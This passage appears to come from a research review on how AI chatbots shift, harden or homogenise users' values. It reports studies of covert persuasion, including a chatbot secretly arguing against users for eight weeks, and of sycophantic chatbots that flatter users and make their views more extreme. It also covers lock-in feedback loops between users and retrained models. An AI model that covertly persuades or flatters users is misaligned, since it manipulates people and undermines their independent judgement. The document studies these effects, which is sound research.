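In all these experiments, researchers told the AI system which way to push users, but Rahman and colleagues tested "thinking partners" that were given no side to argue for. The 200 American participants each gave advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit that set personal interests against obligations to other people. One concerned a better-paid job in another city, one a teenager whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and one a young man who helped care for a disabled sibling and wanted to move out. After each piece of advice, participants filled in part of Schwartz's questionnaire, with 19 new portraits each time.

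Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, 50 per model. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text the researchers had produced from the same three models' outputs. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma and appeared in the same chat window, so the comparison tests the effect of conversation beyond that of reading AI-written text.

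The effect of each model is the change among its users minus the change in the control group:

effect = (M₂ − M₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

Here M is the average score for personal minus social focus among the model's users, C is the same average in the control group, and the numbers refer to the first and second dilemmas. For ChatGPT the effect was 0.43 points. The standard deviation before anyone used AI was 0.84, so d = 0.43 / 0.84 = 0.51. For Claude d was 0.46, and for Gemini it was 0.37. By the third dilemma, minutes later, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

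Nearly all of the shift was in self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Participants rated concern for others almost as highly as before. In the woman's case, the job would seem more important, while her father would matter about as much as before. Participants liked all three models, but how much they liked them didn't predict how far their values shifted, so a user's impression of a chatbot is a poor guide to its influence.

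People's values can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in which values people ranked above others or in the advice they wrote. Right after the conversations, the rankings were if anything slightly more varied. By the third dilemma, people who had used a chatbot did differ less from one another in how strongly they put some values above others, but nobody has explained why. The experiment could also have missed convergence, because it could reliably detect only changes of about 23 degrees or more in how widely people's priorities were spread on Schwartz's circle of values.

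Rahman and colleagues' experiment can't confirm that the Western skew of general-purpose models caused the shift, though they consider that the most plausible place to start. Conversation took about four minutes longer than reading and made people think and type, so any lively discussion of a stranger's career might bring ambition to mind. Repeating the experiment with a model that leans towards family duty would help separate the two explanations. The slant would be the likely cause if that model's users moved towards social focus, and the conversation itself would be if they became more ambitious instead.

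### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

A change of mind can also be an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) evaluates chatbots' influence by comparing it with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then repeat the survey. Many people would consider the resulting changes in opinion legitimate whichever way they went.

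Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans about some of 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, before and after each person chatted with one of six models. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and a control group talked about travel. The proposals dealt with taxes, benefits, energy, voting and AI. One was that chatbots should draw on the views of a user's national organisations, regardless of those organisations' human rights records.

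Of the people who discussed the proposals with a chatbot, 44 per cent said it had changed their views. Their answers on American politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, although some of that movement occurred because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time. Where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, talking to the chatbot tended to raise it too, and the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, even though one was China's DeepSeek and the rest were American.

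The match is reassuring only up to a point. It could also arise if the experts who prepared the briefings shared a slant with the models' training text, and the comparison can't rule this out. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write a briefing from a neutral standpoint, and that deliberative polling rests on Western liberal ideas that a Confucian or communitarian might not share. This limits the method's use as a test for culturally specific systems. The match was also incomplete, since deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points while chatting left it about the same, perhaps because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

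### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, the researchers chose what participants discussed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

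Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. The gap fits a broader puzzle described in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that AI changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, yet there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments.

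The small effect is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly turn its users against a policy. It is weaker evidence about values, because an economic policy probably comes up rarely in conversations with a chatbot, while duty and ambition are involved whenever somebody asks about a job, a marriage or an ageing parent. A slant on family duty would therefore have many more chances to influence people. If every eight weeks added another point, the change would be six or seven points after a year, but the influence might equally fade as fast as it built up.

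### Why some effects last longer than others

In election experiments, partisan chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations that left people less confident in their political beliefs than a non-political chat did.

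| Study | What changed | Time to last measurement | Effect still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Minutes | Almost none |
| Lyu and colleagues | Pattern of moral verdicts | Two weeks | 59 to 74 per cent |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral verdicts | Two weeks | All of it |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence in political beliefs | Up to 21 days | Still detectable |
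| Vanguard | Political opinions | One month | About half in Britain, a third in the United States |

The effects that lasted came from systems that argued for a position. In the two studies of moral verdicts, the researchers later asked about the same cases, so a participant could simply remember an argument about the manager and his relative. Rahman and colleagues used a harder test, because their models didn't argue for anything and the last questionnaire followed an unfamiliar dilemma. Their result therefore doesn't show that value priorities always return to their earlier order. They cite earlier research in which a 30-minute exercise aimed at particular values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. A national chatbot that openly argued for filial duty might have a more lasting influence than a general-purpose model that merely emphasizes careers.

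In the Hong Kong study, participants' verdicts had, if anything, moved a little further after two weeks. By contrast, the political effects shrank by at least half within a month, and Teng and colleagues cite a finding that people's conformity to one another's opinions fades within three days. To explain the difference, they suggest that chatbots tailor arguments better than people do. But only 47 people took part in the follow-up, so chance is a serious alternative explanation until someone repeats the experiment.

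Even a brief effect can have lasting consequences if someone makes a decision while it lasts. The woman might accept the job an hour after the conversation and still be living abroad long after her priorities have returned to normal. People who consult a chatbot every day could also renew the effect before it fades, although no experiment has tracked value priorities through months of ordinary use.

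### Can American participants stand in for everyone?

Most of this evidence comes from Americans, and experiments outside the West are scarce. The Hong Kong study is the main exception, but its participants were young, educated and fluent in both English and Chinese. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian writers changed their essays when they used AI suggestions, but did not measure whether the writers' values changed too.

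Some of the findings probably apply widely. Slanted systems using models from both American and Chinese companies changed opinions or verdicts in the United States, Canada, Poland and Hong Kong. A well-made argument can very likely persuade people elsewhere too.

The size and direction of a shift in value priorities are much less likely to carry over to other countries. Americans already place more weight on personal ambition than people in many other countries do, so a model that encourages it is mostly repeating a familiar view. A Jordanian who starts out valuing ambition less might shift more in response to the same advice, or she might find it so foreign that she ignores it or becomes more attached to the duties it leaves out. The American results are compatible with all of these outcomes. They also don't show how a Jordanian system that shares her values from the start would affect her,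 since Rahman and colleagues tested only general-purpose models and the chatbots in the experiments on moral verdicts argued for whatever the researchers had chosen.

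## Do users' values harden when the system agrees with them?

A Jordanian who asks a Jordanian AI system about her ill father will probably get answers that reflect much of what she already believes. Her values could then harden, meaning that she holds them more strongly, takes them to a greater extreme or becomes less willing to give them up. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users whatever the merits of their views.

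A sycophantic chatbot would praise this woman for staying and her sister for leaving, whereas a culturally matched system favors one set of values and agrees only with users who share them. The number who share them depends on the question. For example, a system that affirmed a child's duty to care for an ill parent would agree with nearly every Chinese respondent to the World Values Survey but only about half the German ones. Experiments on sycophancy can therefore suggest how a culturally matched system might affect the users it agrees with, but they are a poor guide to its effect on the rest.

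### How agreement could strengthen a value

People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "going up by two", tried only numbers that fitted the guess, and became confident in it, although the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found signs that using AI can heighten this bias. A chatbot that responds to a guess with more examples that fit it makes the user more confident in the guess without testing it.

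Users also help produce the agreement they get. Selective exposure is the habit of choosing sources that are likely to support your views, and a chatbot makes this easy because the user writes the question. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions of an early conversational AI search system than of an ordinary search engine, and that the imbalance grew when the system's answers favored their opinion.

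One-sided information can also harden users' values. An answer can mislead even when every fact in it is true, for example if it describes how lonely ill parents get but leaves out the brother who lives next door. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with chatbots. Talking to agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that some chatbots in Rathje and Ye's third experiment supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the hardening, while the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbots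 as unbiased.

These chatbots had instructions to agree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on attitudes. The abstract reports that the disagreeable chatbots made views less extreme and less certain, but according to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, they did neither compared with the control group.

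The third route is training, because people reward agreement when they rate answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones, and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back for similar advice.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Suppose two drafts are equally good, but raters pick the more agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. In the usual formula for ratings, agreement then adds

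b = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

to a draft's score. A standard form of post-training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(score/β), where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the extra 0.2 multiplies the odds of the agreeable draft by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to produce each draft half the time would now produce the agreeable one 88 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, and the effect requires pairs of drafts that differ in how far they agree with the user. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard pairs often express nearly the same values.

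It is less clear that users want ever more agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people talk with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more agreeable than the usual commercial ones, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps current products are already about as agreeable as most users like.

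### How often ordinary chatbots agree

Commercial models often agree with their users. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. The forum's verdicts reflect the norms of its users, most obviously American ones, so readers elsewhere might find some of the models' answers that sided with the poster fair.

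Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined roughly 300,000 real conversations with Claude that involved some subjective judgement. In 28 per cent of them, Claude strongly supported the values the user had expressed. It reframed those values in about 7 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. It also tended to mirror users, for instance by bringing up authenticity when they had. Mirroring can be good manners as well as sycophancy, and these counts don't distinguish the two or measure how the conversations affected users.

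Sycophancy doesn't seem to be rising steadily. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

In the trial by Cheng and colleagues that came closest to everyday use, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The endorsed group then rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a conflict, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent after agreeable ones.

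In another of their experiments, some participants believed the reply came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Labelling a national chatbot as an AI would therefore probably do little to protect its users from this effect.

Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a critical one can't show how much of the difference between their users is due to hardening, because the critical chatbot may have softened people while the agreeable one left them unchanged. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. This is also a problem for anyone trying to avoid sycophancy by building a system that doesn't take sides.

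In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood, and increasingly so as the weeks passed. They were more certain of their views than users of the challenging chatbot, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Their certainty didn't build up over time.

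This is fairly good evidence against the idea that every conversation with an agreeable chatbot strengthens the user's convictions, but it isn't decisive for culturally specific systems. Participants could choose among 16 topics, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it may seldom have affirmed the same belief twice, whereas a system that favours family duty would affirm it whenever family came up.

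The trial also points to a slower way for values to harden. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with other people, but if the woman stops asking the cousin who would have told her to take the job, she misses an objection that the chatbot won't raise.

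### Agreeable chatbots that moderate choices

The largest test of sycophancy and decisions came out the opposite way from what most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger or how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or talked for a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one with instructions to make them feel confident in their leaning. For each decision,

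polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down.

If agreement hardens people, this gap should grow. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but didn't significantly widen it compared with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

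This is probably because 38 per cent of the considerations pointed the other way, and some of them were new to the user. Where a task had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate. So agreement pushes people further in the direction they already lean, but useful information can have a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The woman's system might moderate her view even while siding with her, if it mentions the reasons for going.

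I wouldn't extend this result to deeply held values. Most participants had probably first seen the decision only minutes before and had little attachment to their leaning. The moral tasks gave much the same result as the others, but deciding whether to send a stranger part of three dollars is very different from deciding whether to leave a sick father.

A smaller experiment also found little sign that agreement keeps people from changing their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss with a GPT-3.5 chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection.

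| Chatbot | Participants | Changed their stance |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposed the user | 27 | 16 (59 per cent) |
| Always reinforced the user | 27 | 9 (33 per cent) |
| Gave both sides | 29 | 9 (31 per cent) |

Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The opposing and reinforcing chatbots differed almost as much, but the same test gives p ≈ 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With groups this small, a few people can determine whether a difference is significant. The reinforcing and balanced chatbots had nearly identical results.

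Participants then discussed the topic with a human partner who had been told to disagree with them. Those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 per cent of exchanges, compared with 31 per cent for those who had used the opposing one. The first group had apparently picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner, which would be surprising if their views had just become more entrenched.

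### "Did not change" is not "hardened"

Two thirds of the people who used the reinforcing chatbot kept their stance. Song and colleagues recorded only whether someone supported the statement, opposed it or had no clear view, so they did not measure whether those people became more or less sure of their stance.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used a measure that can tell these apart. They had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), read an AI's response, and then set the slider again. Nobody could choose 50. Subtracting 50 from a rating gives a number x, whose sign shows which side the person is on and whose size shows how strongly. For someone who stays on the same side,

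hardening = |x after| − |x before|.

Suppose the woman rates "a daughter should stay" at 70 before talking to a chatbot, so x is 20. Her view has hardened by 15 if she ends at 85, and softened by 15 if she ends at 55. Song and colleagues would have counted both as no change.

In 28.7 per cent of all responses, people kept their view and held it more strongly after the AI agreed with them. The AI agreed in only about 57 per cent of trials (63.3 per cent of factual trials and half of opinion trials), so views became stronger after roughly half of the agreeing responses. When the AI disagreed, people switched sides nearly half the time, so in this experiment disagreement was at least as powerful as agreement.

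Not all of that strengthening can be attributed to the AI, because no group set the slider twice without reading a response in between. In 19.3 per cent of cases people moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread it, which suggests that answers were quite unstable. In the factual half the AI was always right, so people who became surer were often just learning. Belief strength rose less clearly on opinions, which are closer to values.

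A slider also measures only part of what people mean by hardening. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices but made them 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident that they had decided well. Whether people seem to harden therefore depends on whether researchers measure choices or confidence. The woman might also stay at 70 but become harder to persuade. To test for this, researchers could show everyone the same good counterargument after the conversation and compare how far people move.

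### From agreeing with a person to agreeing with a culture

Researchers have studied in some detail how AI systems' agreement affects individuals, but they have hardly studied the effects of agreement with a whole culture. The closest experiment matched chatbots to people's politics. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans whether the country should spend more or less on defence, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. All three used the same facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally.

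Each slanted chatbot moved people's average answer toward its position. People tended to follow a chatbot that shared their values, as liberals did with the one that favoured cuts. Over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured increases resisted it, as did a third of the conservatives who talked to the one that favoured cuts. Some of those who resisted ended up further from the chatbot's position than they had started. If people respond to culturally specific systems in the same way, a foreign system could harden the values of people who find it alien, and a local replacement might harden those same values by agreeing with them.

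The finding about resistance is tentative, and Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory. The finding rests partly on the researchers' reading of the conversations, and 178 of the 514 people recruited didn't complete the study properly. Earlier large experiments on factual corrections rarely produced this kind of backfire. The finding also may not carry over to people from different countries, since American liberals and conservatives share a language, a legal system and much else that Jordanians and Dutch people don't.

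Agreement from a cultural system may also work differently from flattery. The woman can discount a chatbot's statement that she is right as politeness, but if it tells her that a good daughter stays, it appears to be reporting what people around her think. She may give that more weight, particularly if her relatives have read the same thing. Agreement could also have little effect, since a value that everyone she knows already shares may not harden much further.

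An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by randomly assigning Jordanian and Dutch users to a system with Jordanian or Dutch values. Both systems would need the same language skills and the same local facts. Otherwise a Jordanian might prefer the Jordanian system because it gives more accurate nursing costs for Amman, and her greater confidence would not be evidence about her values.

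## Can users and models lock each other into a narrow set of views?

A woman who hears from a chatbot that good daughters stay may repeat it to her cousins, put it in a post or give the answer a thumbs-up. If developers train the next model on that post and that rating, that model will learn partly from its predecessor's advice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop can lead a population to settle on false beliefs, and to hold them so confidently that contrary evidence hardly changes their minds. Their mathematical proof is the clearest part of the case, but it depends on levels of trust that nobody has measured.

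### Counting the same evidence twice

The proof concerns a quantity with a true value. Suppose 100 people each look after a parent with a certain illness and want to know how many hours of care a week such a parent needs. Each week's observation is a little off. Someone working alone would average their observations and grow steadily more certain and closer to the truth.

These people also consult a chatbot, which learns from all of them and from some observations of its own. Each side combines its own observations with what it learns from the other, and gives more weight to the more certain source. Certainty is measured as precision, or 1 divided by the variance of a belief, and the precisions of independent sources add up.

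Two trust values limit how much the chatbot and its users influence each other. The chatbot's trust in each user, λ₁, represents how strongly its developers train it on users' views. Each user's trust in the chatbot is λ₂. With a trust of 1, each side counts the other's certainty in full, and with a trust of 0.1, it counts only a tenth of it.

Let u be a user's certainty, a the chatbot's, and p the certainty that either has earned from its own observations. With N − 1 users and one chatbot, each round gives

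new a = p + (N − 1)λ₁u

new u = p + λ₂a.

The second line contains the mistake. It adds the chatbot's certainty to the user's as if the two were independent, although part of the chatbot's certainty came from this same user. She counts her own observations again, and the chatbot then learns from her inflated certainty. One full circuit of the loop multiplies the recycled certainty by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

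If trust is 0.08 in both directions, the result for 100 users is 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64, and the echo of any observation fades to about 1 per cent of its original weight after ten circuits. If trust is 0.12, the result is 1.44, and the echo grows to 38 times its original weight after ten circuits. New observations arrive at a steady rate while the echo grows exponentially, so the errors in the earliest observations determine the group's answer.

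Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs eventually reach the truth if the product is 1 or less, and that they have zero chance of doing so if the product is above 1. They also simulated the model 15 times at each setting. With a product of 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth, while at 1.1 every run ended on a wrong value.

"Wrong" here means only that the group's answer is not exactly true, and it could still be close. If the true figure is 20 hours and the early observations happened to average 20.3, everyone would become sure of 20.3, which would do little harm. The certainty is more worrying than the error, because if a new treatment later halved the hours needed, people's fresh observations would count for almost nothing.

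Lock-in can happen even when trust varies across users. In an extension of the theorem, lock-in depends on the sum of λ₁λ₂ over all users, provided trust changes slowly. If the chatbot's trust in each user is 0.12, ten of 100 users who trust it completely contribute 10 × 0.12 × 1 = 1.2 to the sum, which is enough to lock in the other 90 as well, even if they trust the chatbot only slightly.

Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a fairly weak condition, since with 100 users it requires trust of just over 0.1 in each direction. But they caution that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If training divides a fixed amount of influence among all users, λ₁ shrinks as their number rises and (N − 1)λ₁ stays the same, so a chatbot with a hundred million users would be no closer to lock-in than one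 with a hundred.

### A simulation and a year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested whether beliefs expressed in words behave the same way by simulating 100 people with the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person held a one-sentence opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1 Nano, whose views came from the group's opinions, and then revised their opinions according to an assigned level of trust. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

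On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring when she had cancer. Opinions on her began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

One exchange from that run is an example of double counting. A simulated person believed that Ginsburg's choice was selfish, and the authority repeated that sentence word for word. The person took this as "confirmation" and concluded that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

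The simulation is good evidence that language models can fall into this loop, but weak evidence about people. The instructions described the authority as having expertise, and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. This probably accounts for some of the movement towards the extremes. The simulated people also got no new evidence from outside, whereas real people read the news and have relatives who disagree with them.

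Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to OpenAI's models. It covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation, arranged the concepts in a tree with related ones on the same branch, and picked out the 2.5 per cent most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

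Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and B the number on that branch,

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

If every pair of concepts in a tree of 10,000 shared a branch of 100, the average of T/B would be 100 and diversity would be 0.5. Diversity ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for completely unrelated ones.

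Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, and both changes were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall with use among heavy users. They suggest that people may discover more uses for a chatbot as they get to know it, which would work against any narrowing.

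In the more direct test, Qiu and colleagues examined the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If each version has learned from users and strengthens what it learned, diversity should start to fall faster at each switch. It did so on the main measure at all three switches with enough data, although some other measures did not show this for the last GPT-3.5 update. They also compared the same heavy users before and after updates. All six versions of this analysis pointed to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

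Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version can differ from the old one in its abilities, its tone and what it refuses, and any of these could change what people ask about. A change in the trend on the day of a switch therefore suggests that the new version affected users' messages, but it doesn't show that the version had learned users' earlier views and repeated them back. The analysis also measured what people wrote to a chatbot, and someone can stop asking about religion without changing her beliefs about it.

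*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that WildChat's users are highly unusual, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection. Compared with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, WildChat contains too many expert users and too much automated use. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months. The population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. Similar turnover could explain some of the trends in WildChat, though not the changes within individual heavy users.

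Habit is another possible explanation. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that they settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. People can therefore become more repetitive without absorbing any views from the model. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made users experiment again, so a new model can also broaden what people write. But the study examined the wording of requests, and habit alone would more likely produce a gradual decline than a sudden change in trend on the day of an update.

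### Bias passed from people to AI and back to people

Laboratory experiments can show more clearly what caused a change. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) set up a chain of people and AI in which each link learned from the one before. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers said "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

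New participants then did the task alongside the program. They gave their own answer to each set before seeing the program's, so they couldn't copy it. Before working with it, they had answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the program they averaged 56.3 per cent, reaching 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the program in the chain with people, the bias didn't grow.

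The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it called every set sad. If the data contain no other useful pattern, the best strategy is to guess the more common answer every time. Questions about values could have a similar effect, because raters who know the same facts may still disagree about whether the woman should stay with her father. A model trained to predict their ratings could turn a small majority into a near-unanimous one, for the same reason that models selected for the best average match drop minority views.

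People's beliefs about AI also mattered. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the program but 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, the figure was 32 per cent. Cheng and colleagues found that an AI label did not change the effect of agreement, so labels may matter more when the AI disagrees with the user.

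The same process can improve people's judgement. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But they underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them, which would make its influence harder to correct.

Most of these tasks had a right answer, and none of them concerned a moral value. In the closest one, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They chose White men more often after seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men.

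Glickman and Sharot also didn't complete the loop, because they didn't retrain the program on data from the people it had influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this last step, retraining the same systems on people's more uniform output, as still unstudied.

### One global model or several national ones

Qiu and colleagues don't discuss national AI systems, so this application of their model is only an illustration. If the 100 users with trust of 0.12, whose shared chatbot gave 1.44, were split equally between two national chatbots, each group would give 50 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.72. This is below the threshold, so dividing the population seems to prevent lock-in.

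But people may trust a chatbot more if they see it as "our own", and its developers may train it more heavily on local users. If trust rises to 0.15 in both directions, each group gives 50 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 1.125, and both countries lock in separately, possibly on different answers. If only the users' trust rises and the chatbot's stays at 0.12, the result is 0.9 and neither country locks in.

Splitting the population may also make no difference. If each chatbot divides a fixed amount of influence among its users, halving the number of users doubles λ₁ to 0.24, and 50 × 0.24 × 0.12 is 1.44 again. A country's size is therefore a poor guide to its risk. It would be more useful to know how much people defer to the system and how strongly its training follows them.

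A simpler calculation shows what kind of diversity each arrangement would preserve. Suppose people rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how free a grown child should be to put her own plans first. Two equally large countries have averages of 3 and 7, and the standard deviation in each is 2. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, splits neatly into two parts:

total variance = variance within countries + variance between countries' averages.

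At first this is 4 + 4 = 8. Suppose one global model then pulls everyone halfway towards the overall average of 5, or two national models pull people halfway towards their own country's average.

| | Country averages | Within countries | Between countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 3 and 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One global model | 4 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two national models | 3 and 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

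The national models leave two and a half times as much variety in the world as the global model, but all of the extra variety is between countries. Within each country, people have become exactly as alike as they would under the global model, so a comparison of national averages alone would show no loss of variety.

A woman with the typical view in the first country, 3, moves to 4 under the global model and stays at 3 under the national one. Her neighbour, who holds an unusual view, 7, moves to 6 under the global model and to 5 under the national one. So the national model protects the majority's view, but it moves people who disagree with the majority further from their own views than the global model does.

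Actual general-purpose models give answers that lean more towards self-expression than the world average. If the global model pulled everyone halfway towards 7, the countries' averages would become 5 and 7. The total variance would still be 2, but only the first country's average would have moved. Advocates of national AI systems can fairly complain about this even if a global model leaves the same amount of diversity either way.

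The halfway pull is a strong assumption. Rahman and colleagues found no convergence in people's value rankings after a conversation with a general-purpose model, and any real pull could be much weaker, or different for a national model. If people trusted national models more and moved three quarters of the way, the variance within each country would fall from 4 to 0.25.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, make a more formal case for local systems. In their model, people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI. The AI is itself retrained on people's beliefs:

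next output = ρ × current output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of beliefs.

When retraining is fast enough, meaning ρ is below a certain value, practically no choice of training weights makes people better informed across a realistic range of societies, because the AI keeps feeding back distortions it has just absorbed. With slower retraining, some choices do. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that separate local AIs, each trained on the group that knows a topic firsthand, leave people better informed on every topic than having no AI does. Replacing these local AIs with a single global one makes people worse informed on at least one topic.

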